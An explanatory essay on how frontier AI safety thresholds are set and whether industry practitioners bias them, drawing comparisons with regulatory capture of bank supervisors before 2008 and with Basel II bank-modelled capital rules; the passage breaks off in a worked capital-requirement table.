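# Industry practitioners and bias in setting frontier AI safety thresholds

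## How AI safety thresholds are set and what would count as bias

A frontier AI safety threshold ties a level of dangerous ability in an AI model to something the developer must then do, such as add safeguards, hold back a release or stop training. "Frontier" means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Most thresholds are if-then commitments, in which the company promises that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, it will not go ahead until certain protections are in place. A policy that sets out these commitments is generally called a safety framework. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds of their own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models, covers twelve published policies.

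The people who write these frameworks mostly work for the companies that the frameworks bind. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the frameworks as industry-led attempts to define thresholds, largely in qualitative or capability terms. Lawmakers in the European Union and California have since built legal duties on them. An industry practitioner is someone whose technical experience comes from working at a company the threshold would bind. Practitioners know things about what models can do and how they fail that few other people know, but they are also paid by a business that a strict threshold would slow down. Practitioner priority means giving their experience more weight than other evidence in setting, testing or revising a threshold. It could make thresholds better informed, and it could also shift them toward what suits the industry.

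### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold is the greatest probability and severity of harm that somebody is willing to accept. US aviation regulators, for example, want failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's annual risk of death from any one plant as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A capability threshold describes something a model can do rather than a probability of harm. The developer treats that ability, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, as a sign that the risk has become too high.

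A model's abilities are an imperfect sign of its risk, because the harm that follows also depends on how many people want to misuse them, how competent those people are and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues therefore consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds. But they also think that nobody can yet estimate AI risk well enough to base decisions directly on the estimates, since there are few past incidents to learn from and even experts have a poor understanding of why models fail. They recommend that a company first define an acceptable level of risk, then build a risk model (a map of the paths from a model's abilities to actual harm), find the ability at which the estimated risk would pass the limit, and make that ability the capability threshold. Decisions about particular models then depend mainly on capability tests, whose results are much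 less uncertain than risk estimates.

Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds, because the harm would fall largely on people outside the company. If regulators do not set them, they think companies should. Companies could still set capability thresholds, but regulators would need enough expertise to check the reasoning behind them. The argument draws on Abrahamsen and Aven (2012), *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, which analyzes Norwegian offshore oil, where regulations required each operator to set its own criteria for acceptable risk. Using expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, Abrahamsen and Aven concluded that criteria written by industry would not in general serve society as a whole. They reasoned from incentives and did not measure how far industry's criteria would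 fall short.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that AI developers usually set capability thresholds instead of risk thresholds. A company that does this answers two questions at once: how much risk is acceptable, which is a question for the public, and which capability would pose that much risk, which is a question for engineers. Outsiders cannot easily separate the two answers.

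### Seven steps, with biological weapons as the example

Making a threshold involves seven steps, though companies do not always take them in order or write them all down.

| Step | Kind of question | Who holds most of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the harm | Value judgement, with a technical check on plausibility | Outside specialists and security agencies |
| Decide how much risk is acceptable | Value judgement | No one group |
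| Translate that risk into a capability | Technical, apart from the choice of baseline | Companies on models, governments on attackers |
| Choose a test | Technical, apart from the pass mark | Practitioners |
| Fix the response | Technical on what works, a value judgement on what it may cost | Practitioners |
| Declare the threshold crossed | Technical, with a value judgement when results are unclear | Practitioners |
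| Revise | Both | Practitioners |

Nearly every framework covers help with biological weapons, which makes it a good case to follow. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions for tracking a harm most closely. There must be a plausible path to the harm, tests must be able to measure the relevant ability, the harm must be severe, it must have been out of reach with the tools of about 2021, and it must strike at once or be impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. No experiment could show that the line belongs at thousands of people and not at hundreds. The measurement condition also involves judgment, because it excludes harms that nobody has learned to test for, and practitioners are the people best placed to judge what is testable. Companies also keep their own definitions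 where the law supplies one. Anthropic declines to adopt any statutory meaning of catastrophic risk in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* leaves the company free to define the term differently in its own policy.

The next question is how much added risk is acceptable. Other industries set numerical limits, which vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the tolerated yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people runs from one in a million to one in a hundred billion, depending on the industry and the country. The Dutch nuclear regulator lowers the permitted probability faster than the number of deaths rises. It allows an accident with 10 × N deaths a yearly probability of one in 100,000, divided by N². For 1,000 deaths, N is 100 and the limit is one in a billion, whereas dividing by N alone would give one in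 ten million. Better data would not close gaps like these, because they reflect different views about how to weigh benefits against harms, how much precautions should cost and how careful to be under uncertainty.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives such a figure for biological weapons in its framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI a score of 20% for defining its risk tolerance, because OpenAI's definition of severe harm has no explicit link to its capability thresholds. A company still accepts some level of risk whenever it releases a model, even if it doesn't state that level.

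The number of added deaths a society will tolerate determines where a capability threshold belongs. If A people a year make a serious attempt at a biological attack with a model's help, the model raises each one's chance of success by Δp, and a successful attack kills D people, then the model adds A × Δp × D expected deaths a year. With invented values of 100 for A and 10,000 for D, a society willing to tolerate one added death a year could accept a Δp of one in a million, and a society willing to tolerate 100 could accept one in 10,000. The threshold belongs at the level of capability that produces the acceptable Δp. As Koessler and colleagues point out, companies know what models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence on how many malicious actors there are and where society is vulnerable. Practitioners therefore have much of the evidence on Δp but very little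 on A.

The published thresholds do not specify Δp. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it gives novices (anyone with a basic technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological threats. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique, objects that this could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them, a 10,000-fold difference. Anthropic's wording is no more precise, as its lower threshold covers models that can "significantly help" people of similar background make and use such weapons.

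Comparing a model with a later baseline also makes it look less dangerous, because some help from AI already counts as normal. OpenAI compares its model with the tools of 2021, while Anthropic, in its higher threshold for novel weapons, compares its model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Errors in setting thresholds need not favour industry, however. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to catastrophe and neglected how likely that was, which can make a threshold stricter than the risk warrants.

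Insiders have their largest advantage in testing. OpenAI's biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Domain experts wrote the questions, some of which concern laboratory troubleshooting. Automated tests come first, each with a score, chosen beforehand, that indicates the model may have crossed the threshold. Expert probing, laboratory studies or outside evaluations can follow. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, and they treat the result as a lower bound because users may later find ways to get more out of the model. Most outsiders have no access to such a version and little experience of how much skill it takes to draw out a model's full ability. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) still includes an admission from October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for doing so,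 such as prompting the model to reason step by step, which an outsider would have had trouble discovering. But choosing the threshold score means weighing the false alarms caused by a low score against the dangerous models missed with a high one, and technical experience alone cannot settle how bad each error is.

The company then decides how it will respond when a model reaches each threshold. At the High level, OpenAI requires strong safeguards against misuse before outside release. At the Critical level, where a model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel agent or could complete the whole engineering cycle without a human, OpenAI commits to halt further development until it has specified adequate protections. For novel weapons, Anthropic promises to extend protections at least as strong as its present ones, which include automated filters and vetted access, to a wider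 set of uses. It recommends stronger protection for the whole industry, enough that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to steal the model or get round its safeguards, but says it cannot commit to that standard alone.

The company also declares when a model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends a decision, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the company has heavily redacted the public risk report. The trust may request a review in other cases, but crossing a biological threshold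 does not by itself require one.

What companies do when tests are inconclusive matters a great deal, and there is evidence of caution. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. In June of that year, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, had already said that the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the High level (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI later classified ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks for its user, as High as a precaution. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, treats this as a significant step. These decisions are evidence against the view that practitioners always lean toward leniency. However, the companies still released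 the models, so the decisions don't show what they would have done if the required response had been a halt.

The last step is revision, which the same people largely control. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. A revision may correct a mistake or lighten a burden, and the published reason is often consistent with either. In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after a model neared the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, so the timing alone is not suspicious,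 but the company was redrafting the rules with a particular model in mind.

### What bias would mean

Bias in setting thresholds is a consistent departure, in one direction, from what an equally informed body with no stake in the outcome would choose. A single lax threshold may be an honest mistake, and honest mistakes fall on both sides. If a regulator would choose a different threshold only because she knows less about the models, the difference is not evidence that practitioners are biased.

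Nobody can look up what an equally informed, disinterested body would have chosen. People who know frontier models well mostly work at the companies or rely on them for access. Even researchers who want regulators to take the lead are rarely completely independent. Koessler and colleagues, for example, disclosed that one of them has a spouse who holds equity in a frontier AI company. Governments also hold intelligence about attackers that practitioners and academics do not normally see, so an equally informed body would have to combine that intelligence with practitioners' knowledge of the models. Disinterested bodies also disagree with each other. The tolerated accident probabilities described above differ by a factor of 100,000, though all come from public authorities with no product to sell. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) identifies the lack of widely agreed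 criteria for when a risk becomes intolerable as a persistent problem. Without such criteria, there is no fixed standard against which to measure bias.

Catastrophes are also rare, so events seldom show that a threshold was too loose. The remaining evidence is indirect, namely the direction of revisions and whether a limit moves when the industry's influence over it changes. Banking and workplace health are useful comparisons because they are older fields, where losses and illness eventually gave some indication of whether the limits had been sound.

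### Four routes by which bias could enter

Bias could enter through commercial incentives, a shared outlook, control of information, or limits set at levels developers can already meet. These can operate together, but a given case may offer evidence for only one of them, and their remedies differ.

Commercial incentive is the most familiar source of bias. A company bears only part of the harm from a disaster, through lawsuits and lost reputation, and strangers bear the rest, so it has reason to prefer a looser limit than the public would. The company also fails to collect many of the benefits, which complicates this calculation. Koessler and colleagues give the example of scientific advances that never show up in revenue. The incentive can bias decisions without anyone being dishonest. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies have strong reasons to find a risk acceptable once they know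 its size, which is an argument for fixing limits in advance, but that fixed limits create pressure to produce low estimates. One of their remedies is to have different assessors estimate different stages of a biological attack, so that no single person's guess decides the result. If commercial incentive matters in practice, we should see thresholds loosen and risk estimates fall as a valuable release approaches.

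A shared outlook can have the same effect with no money involved. People who have similar training, move between the same employers and respect one another come to find the same risks reasonable, which scholars of regulation call cultural capture. OpenAI says its five conditions draw partly on Meta's framework, and notes that its paired reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. This kind of borrowing spreads blind spots as well as good practice. Appointing outsiders may not help much if they come from the same circles. That is one reason to take seriously the proposals that Ziosi and colleagues collect for input from the public and from panels with varied membership. An expert consensus that broke up when people from other backgrounds joined would be strong evidence of cultural capture.

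If a company selects the evidence a neutral official sees, she can reason well and still set the threshold in the wrong place. OpenAI may redact its published results to protect intellectual property or safety, and it decides when a model warrants outside evaluation. Some secrecy is necessary, since a full account of how a model helps with a pathogen would be dangerous. Evidence of this kind of bias would come from what outsiders find once they gain better access.

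A feasibility-based limit is set at a level industry can already meet, whether or not that is where harm becomes unacceptable. Feasibility is a legitimate consideration. Under the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", a firm may stop reducing a risk once the cost of further measures would be grossly out of proportion to their benefit. But many industries also set a ceiling on risk, above which cost cannot justify leaving the risk in place. A safety framework without a stated risk threshold has no such ceiling, so practicability alone can end up determining the limit, and practitioners are the ones who know what is practicable. This kind of bias can be recognized by a limit that matches current practice and tightens only when compliance becomes cheaper.

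Competition between companies can weaken a threshold even if nobody defers to practitioners. If rivals were about to release equally capable models with poorer protection, a panel with no ties to industry might conclude that holding one company back would sacrifice benefits and prevent little harm, and it might weaken that company's threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic both reason along these lines. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, provided that it judges that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk, acknowledges the change publicly and stays more protective than the rival. In 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to reduce the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did, arguing that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections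 would set the pace.

Both positions depend on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what rival models or other tools already create. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Ziosi and colleagues describe how total risk can rise unnoticed because the baseline keeps shifting. In a hypothetical case where each release is allowed to add 5% to the existing risk, ten releases could raise it by 63%, though each increase would look small. A body with authority over all the companies would have little reason to accept that drift. A weak threshold at a single company may therefore come from its practitioners' influence or from the lack of such a body, which replacing the practitioners would not fix.

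## Bank supervisors before the 2008 financial crisis

Unlike AI thresholds, limits on bank risk came from government officials, who wrote and enforced them, so the industry could influence those limits only through people it did not employ. Many scholars now think it did so without having to bribe anyone, because the officials had come to see risk much as the banks did.

The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) shared the supervision of American banks and savings institutions before the crisis. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the law professor James Kwak (2014) describes how these agencies and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees securities firms, spent most of two decades giving the financial sector what it wanted. All four banking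 agencies relaxed the capital requirements on structured financial products, so banks could expand that business without setting aside much money against losses. The Federal Reserve declined to enforce consumer protection law against the nonbank lenders that bank holding companies owned. The SEC let the big investment banks calculate their required capital with their own statistical models of risk, then hardly used the oversight powers it had received in exchange. The OTS let the lender IndyMac backdate a capital injection to look sounder than it was.

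Officials made some of these choices despite open opposition. When the OCC proposed in 2003 to free national banks from more state laws, it received over 2,700 comment letters. Excluding form letters, the vast majority opposed the plan, but the OCC kept the core of it.

Traditional theories of regulatory capture explain such behavior by self-interest. An agency may depend on fees from the firms it oversees, or an official may hope for a better-paid job at one of them. That account fits the OTS, which seems to have courted fee-paying institutions by promising lax regulation. It fits less well where officials sincerely believed that freer financial markets were good for the public. In August 2008 the economist Willem Buiter attributed part of the Federal Reserve's response to the growing panic to "cognitive regulatory capture", in which officials absorb the industry's aims, interests and view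 of reality "as if by osmosis". Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's Financial Services Authority, later used the term cognitive capture for cases where supervisors solved problems together with a bank instead of enforcing the rules. Kwak calls the phenomenon cultural capture and proposed how officials might come to absorb the industry's views.

### Identification, status and relationships

Kwak begins with identification. People favor those they regard as members of their own group, even when the group was formed at random or by a trivial trait. In experiments with such groups, participants give more money to fellow members, trust them more and punish them less. Trainee officers in the Swiss army, who were randomly assigned to platoons, behaved the same way toward members of their own platoon.

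Bank supervisors could identify with several groups, and Kwak thinks that circumstances pushed them toward the bankers. Between 2009 and the middle of 2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists, so officials often dealt with lobbyists who had once held jobs like theirs. Until 2010, no federal agency's main job was to protect consumers of financial products, and few people became bank supervisors to do that. Kwak describes a visit that year by staff of the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to a large financial institution. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors, but the person, who worked for the bank's regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you." Kwak contrasts this with the Environmental Protection Agency, whose recruits probably arrive with strong views about protecting the environment, and which observers often cite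 as an agency that industry has not captured.

His second mechanism is status. In one experiment, participants took a trivia quiz, and the organizers then named some of them "stars", in effect at random. Other players later offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. People also imitate those they look up to, even on subjects where the admired person has no special skill. Finance had high status. Its pay was very high, films and books had made it glamorous, and at the peak financial firms hired 40% of the Princeton seniors who went straight into work. It also had intellectual prestige, and famous economists supported the new risk models. Officials who did not follow the mathematics had to choose between these largely untested models and an old rule that everyone knew to be crude, which counted every mortgage as exactly half as risky as every commercial loan.

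As Kwak accepts, deferring to famous economists is often sensible, but one of his own examples suggests that status cannot fully explain whose views were taken seriously. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, one of the world's leading finance scholars, told the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalization was making the system less stable. The Fed's vice chair and a former Treasury secretary both criticized him strongly, and policy did not change, although he had as much academic standing as anyone in the room. Something besides standing must have decided the response, perhaps how well his message fit what the audience already believed.

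The third mechanism, relationships, works even on officials who do not want to join a bank, because people care what those they see often think of them. A study of supermarket cashiers found that a cashier's speed depended on the productivity of the colleagues behind her, who could watch her work, but only if their shifts overlapped substantially with hers. Kwak also quotes the blogger Steve Randy Waldman, who attended a friendly meeting at the Treasury. Although the Treasury gave him only cookies, he left with more sympathy for the officials and judged that he had been "corrupted, a little".

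Banks have the advantage in rulemaking because they can keep meeting with regulators. Consumer groups were heard while Congress debated financial reform in 2009 and 2010, but once the agencies began writing the detailed rules, few had the staff to visit month after month. Early in 2011 Gary Gensler, who chaired the derivatives regulator, estimated that large institutions or corporations accounted for more than 90% of his agency's 475 meetings over five months.

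Most of this evidence is indirect. The experiments measure generosity, trust and imitation among students, soldiers and cashiers, and nobody has run one on a supervisor deciding how much capital a bank should hold. The evidence from inside agencies is mainly anecdotal, and several of the best anecdotes date from after the crisis.

The most direct example comes from a later SEC investigation of Goldman Sachs over a mortgage security called ABACUS. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, discusses internal emails from the investigation. James Kidney, a veteran SEC lawyer, wanted to pursue senior executives and warned colleagues not to "adopt the thinking of those sponsoring these structures". Reid Muoio, who headed the team investigating such securities, wrote of defendants as "good people who have done one bad thing". Kwak reads this as sympathy with a class of people who resembled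 the SEC's lawyers. But he also says he cannot judge whether the SEC could have won the broader case, and doubt about winning would have been an ordinary reason not to bring it.

### Dependence on the industry's information

Supervisors also relied on the banks for much of what they knew. Wendy Wagner, a legal scholar whom Kwak cites, coined the term "information capture" for one consequence. American agencies must consider every submission on a proposed rule, so an interest group can inundate them with complex material, and officials with too little time fall back on shortcuts. This can happen whenever officials lack the means to review the industry's submissions skeptically, even if no one lies and the officials don't like the industry.

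Complexity also strengthens the social pressures. A supervisor who cannot check a claim about a derivative herself relies more on the speaker's manner, credentials and familiarity to decide whether to trust it. Kwak therefore expects cultural capture to matter most where issues are technical, the agency has little capacity and it is hard to tell who gains from each policy.

In a chapter of the same book, McCarty adds that how much an agency can learn from a firm's behavior can depend on how close the agency's preferences are to the firm's. A firm that expects hostility has reason to reveal little. An agency might therefore learn more by becoming more like the industry, but then be less inclined to use what it learned against the industry's wishes. This may make it hard to gain practitioners' knowledge without also adopting their outlook.

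Regulators cannot avoid some dependence on the firms they oversee. *Corrupt or Collaborative*, a report by CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, observes that firms know more than either their clients or their regulators, so regulators cannot do their work without a great deal of contact with them. Consultants interviewed compliance officers, lawyers and former regulators for the report on condition of anonymity, and even these interviewees disagreed about whether capture existed.

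### Whether this was capture

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited the book in which Kwak's chapter appears, define capture narrowly. Regulation must shift away from the public interest and toward the industry's, consistently or repeatedly, and the industry's own intent and action must cause the shift. This definition excludes rules that happen to please banks and mistakes that officials made on their own.

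Kwak concedes that pre-crisis supervision does not clearly meet this standard. To show that a policy departed from the public interest, a critic has to rely on what people could have known at the time. A later disaster is not enough, because a reasonable policy can still turn out badly. (Kwak doubts that the crisis was just bad luck of this kind, but allows that it could have been.) Reasonable people could also disagree about many of the policies. In 1995, for instance, while a Californian named Barbara Smiley was suing Citibank over late fees on her credit card, the OCC proposed a regulation that classed late fees as interest. Under that reading, Citibank's fees were bound only by the law of South Dakota, where it had put its card business. The Supreme Court deferred to the OCC, and Citibank won. The timing looks bad, but freeing banks from fifty different sets of fee rules might have made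 credit cheaper, and the OCC might have reached the same view simply by reading the statute.

Other decisions are harder to excuse. Congress had written a 1994 law against abusive home loans to cover certain types of mortgage, whatever the type of lender, so the Federal Reserve's decision not to examine nonbank lenders seems to go against the law's purpose. Backdating IndyMac's capital is also hard to defend on any view of the public interest. These cases are better evidence that capture explains particular decisions than that it explains financial deregulation as a whole.

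Ideology may also have caused the decisions. Academic finance, at least in its popular form, appeared to justify free markets. Conservative think tanks promoted the idea, and presidents from Ronald Reagan onward appointed officials who had favored deregulation long before they reached Washington. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, recalled that the hard part of his work was telling cultural capture apart from "plain old ideology". An official who believes in efficient markets because she read the economics will sign the same rule as one who believes in them because she admires bankers, so the cause can't be inferred from the decision alone.

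Another problem is that people have always deferred to status and favored their friends, so those tendencies alone cannot explain why supervision loosened when it did. Kwak replies that the tendencies grew stronger because financial products became more complex, lobbying budgets grew and the pay gap between banks and agencies widened. That is plausible, but more lobbying and complexity would also have helped the industry under the older theories of capture, so the timing does not favor his explanation over them.

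Kwak concludes that cultural capture probably "lent a helping hand" and that in most cases nobody will be able to prove it decided the outcome. He argues that policymakers should guard against it anyway, because rules aimed only at bribery leave every other form of influence open. This is a fair argument for precaution, but it does not show how large the bias was.

### What officials' careers show

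Careers are easier to observe than outlooks, so economists have used them to look for bias on a larger scale. Some have studied officials who leave to work for banks, asking whether the hope of such a job makes supervisors lenient. This question concerns commercial incentive more than culture.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected about 35,000 online career profiles of current and former banking regulators to compare two explanations. If supervisors go easy on banks in return for jobs ("quid pro quo"), fewer of them should move to the private sector when enforcement is strict. If banks want people who understand the rules ("regulatory schooling"), more people should join the agencies to learn the rules in strict periods, and more should leave for better-paid private-sector jobs. They measured strictness by counting the most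 severe formal actions, such as orders to stop an unsafe practice and the withdrawal of deposit insurance.

They found that moves in both directions rose with enforcement. The association was much larger for people entering the agencies than for people leaving. It held when they compared states within the same year, so the national business cycle does not explain it. If officials were simply trading leniency for jobs, we would expect the opposite pattern. The finding also suggests a different bias, because officials who expect to sell their knowledge of the rules have a reason to prefer complicated ones.

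Lucca and colleagues call this evidence "admittedly naïve to some extent". Aggregate data cannot show how any one official treated the bank that later hired her, and a few favors at large banks might not show up in an average. Their results on retention may matter more for the quality of supervision. Regulators with advanced degrees stayed about two years less than others, and the median stay was six years. About 88% of regulators who joined in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with about 64% of those who joined two decades later. Before the crisis, agencies lost the most staff to the private sector when banks were doing well.

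Financial firms seem to take less risk after they hire former regulators. Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, followed executives of American financial firms from 2001 to 2015. In the quarter after a firm hired an ex-regulator, its firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average, and its borrowing relative to its assets also fell. The effect did not appear when the recruit came from an agency that did not regulate the firm. Shive and Forster found little sign of lighter fines or less enforcement in the two years before or after a hire. However, they could see only public enforcement, and they concluded that any exchange of favors was "not flagrant". They also suggest that some firms made these hires because a regulator had told them to manage risk better, in which case the hire may be more a sign of the improvement than its cause.

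Results like these weaken the case for ending the revolving door. PBS contrasted them with the view of Sheila Bair, a former head of the FDIC, who wanted a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they had regulated. But the results leave Kwak's theory largely unaffected, because it does not depend on the prospect of an industry job.

Studies of people who move the other way, from finance into public office, are more relevant to practitioner priority, because these people bring industry experience to the job of setting limits. *How Do Central Bank Governors Matter?* (Mishra and Reshef, 2019) found the largest effect, using career data on central bank governors around the world from 1970 to 2011. Over an average term of 5.6 years, a governor who had worked in finance was associated with three times as much financial deregulation as one who had not. The difference remained after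 Mishra and Reshef controlled for the government's political orientation, recent crises and the state of the economy. Elisa Wirsching found the same tendency among governors in 32 OECD countries between 1973 and 2005.

A government that wants to deregulate may pick a banker to do it, and controlling for the government's political orientation only partly removes this selection effect. Mishra and Reshef also found similar results for governors who had worked at the International Monetary Fund, a public institution. This suggests a shared way of thinking about markets more than loyalty to former employers. The results don't show that this thinking was wrong, since some of the rules these governors removed may have been worth removing.

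European evidence is weaker. Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues (2023), in *The Reverse Revolving Door in the Supervision of European Banks*, studied 185 executive directors of 13 national supervisors between 2002 and 2019, up to 39% of whom had significant experience in finance. Bank shares fell by about 0.2% on the day a supervisor appointed someone without such experience, but did not change significantly when the appointee had it. Shares rose at banks that had once employed the new director. Before the European Central Bank took over supervision of important banks, those whose national supervisor had more finance veterans on its board also tended to hold less capital and grow faster, though most of these estimates were imprecise.

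Colonnello and colleagues interpreted the pattern as a sign of leniency. But share prices reflect what investors expect a supervisor to do, and investors might welcome a competent supervisor as well as a lenient one. A different, much more cautious summary of *The Reverse Revolving Door in the Supervision of European Banks*, on the publishing institute's website, describes these appointments as generally "inconsequential" for banks' value, capital and growth, apart from a short-lived gain at the director's former bank.

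Experience in finance could instead make a supervisor tougher. Colonnello and colleagues note that technical competence helps a supervisor detect and punish misconduct faster. They add that former bankers may know the banks better, though officials from the public sector may understand the rules better.

Better evidence would come from supervisors' actual judgments, which agencies mostly keep secret. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) obtained the confidential ratings of American bank holding companies from 2005 to 2023. A benchmark built from earlier ratings, financial data and market prices explained 70% to 80% of the variation, so supervisors mostly responded systematically to things that others could observe. Some examiners were persistently stricter than others, and ratings moved with the economic cycle, whether or not examiners had much private information. The benchmark's explanatory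 power limits how far individual examiners' whims or friendships could have distorted ratings. It is much less informative about cultural capture, because if every examiner had shared the market's optimism in 2006, the past ratings and market prices in the benchmark would have reflected that optimism too.

Only one of these studies tried to measure identification itself. In *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, Veltrop and de Haan (2014) surveyed staff at the two Dutch financial supervisors anonymously. One question was whether criticism of the financial sector felt like a personal insult. Staff who had worked longer in finance identified with it more, and those who identified with it more reported doing their jobs less well. Both links were weak, and years in finance accounted for only about 3% of the variation in identification. The performance measure was also a poor stand-in for leniency.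 Supervisors reported how their boss would rate them on things such as completing assigned duties, which they could do well while being much too trusting.

The most useful result of the Dutch survey is that identifying with finance had no significant link to performance among supervisors who felt strongly that supervision was their profession. Kwak had proposed internal devil's advocates, more varied recruitment and an official advocate for the public, all of which balance insiders with other people. The survey suggests that an agency could also encourage insiders to identify more with supervision. Veltrop and de Haan doubt that a waiting period between jobs would help, because identification with finance did not weaken as supervisors spent longer in their posts. But Colonnello and colleagues found that investors reacted more favorably to directors whose time in finance was recent, which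 is some evidence that the ties, or the expertise, do fade over time.

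## Basel rules that let banks model their own risk

From 2007, regulators in many countries let large banks use their own statistical models to calculate how much capital they had to hold against their loans. Capital is mostly shareholders' money, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The change came from Basel II, an agreement by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors write common standards for their countries to adopt. Under Basel II, practitioners' own estimates fed directly into a legal requirement. Economists could later compare those estimates with how many borrowers defaulted, which tests for bias more directly than studying officials' careers does.

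### Why regulators accepted banks' own estimates

Under the first Basel agreement, from 1988, regulators sorted assets into a few classes and gave each class a fixed risk weight between 0% and 100%. A bank multiplied every asset by its weight, added up the results to get its risk-weighted assets, and held capital equal to at least 8% of the total. Ordinary company loans all had a weight of 100%, so a €10 million loan required €800,000 of capital whether the borrower was thriving or close to bankruptcy. Since weaker borrowers paid more interest, banks had a reason to prefer them.

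Banks had the information to measure risk more finely. They kept records of past defaults, saw their customers' accounts, and employed loan officers who knew something about how well each firm was managed. The Basel Committee's *The Internal Ratings-Based Approach* (2001) opened a consultation on using such information to set capital. Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, add that regulators hoped the work would improve banks' modeling and their communication with supervisors.

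Banks estimated the inputs, but the Basel Committee wrote the formula that turned them into capital requirements, and national supervisors had to approve each model. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) describe how this worked in Germany in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. A bank had to show that it had used a model in its own business for at least three years, and supervisors approved the model only when they were satisfied that it was reliable. The bank then had to check the model every year against actual defaults and losses. These serious precautions make the later results more informative than they would be if supervisors had simply taken the banks' word.

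### The capital formula and a worked loan

The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) explains that some borrowers default every year, and that banks can predict the average loss and cover it through interest rates and provisions. Banks hold capital for the years when losses run far above average. The committee wanted losses to exceed a bank's capital no more than once in a thousand years on average, which is a 99.9% confidence level. It gave errors in banks' own estimates as one reason for choosing such a high level.

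For each euro lent, the required capital K is:

K = LGD × [N(z) − PD] × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) ÷ (1 − 1.5 × b)

where z = [G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)] ÷ √(1 − R)

and b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

The inputs are as follows.

- PD, the probability of default, is the share of borrowers of this quality that the bank expects to default within a year under normal business conditions.
- LGD, the loss given default, is the percentage of the debt that the bank would fail to recover from a borrower that defaulted in a downturn.
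- M is the loan's maturity in years, and b adjusts for the extra risk that a longer loan will lose value as the borrower weakens.
- R measures how closely the borrower's fortunes follow the wider economy. For companies with yearly sales of at least €50 million, R is very nearly 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × PD), so it runs from 24% for the safest borrowers down to 12% for the riskiest.
- N is the standard normal distribution function and G is its inverse. G(0.999), about 3.09, stands for the one-in-a-thousand bad year.

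N(z) is the default rate that the formula predicts for such borrowers in that very bad year. Subtracting PD removes the defaults that the bank should already have covered. To get an amount in euros, the bank multiplies K by the exposure at default (EAD). EAD is what the borrower would owe when it defaulted, including any further amount it was likely to draw on a credit line. Multiplying K by 12.5, the inverse of 8%, gives the risk weight.

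Two analysts might disagree about the risk of a €10 million loan to a large company, with a loss given default (LGD) of 45% and a maturity of two and a half years. One puts the probability of default at 1% and the other at 0.75%.

| | PD of 1% | PD of 0.75% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation R | 0.193 | 0.202 |
| Default rate in the very bad year, N(z) | 14.03% | 12.17% |
| LGD × [N(z) − PD] | 5.86% | 5.14% |
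| Maturity adjustment | 1.260 | 1.289 |
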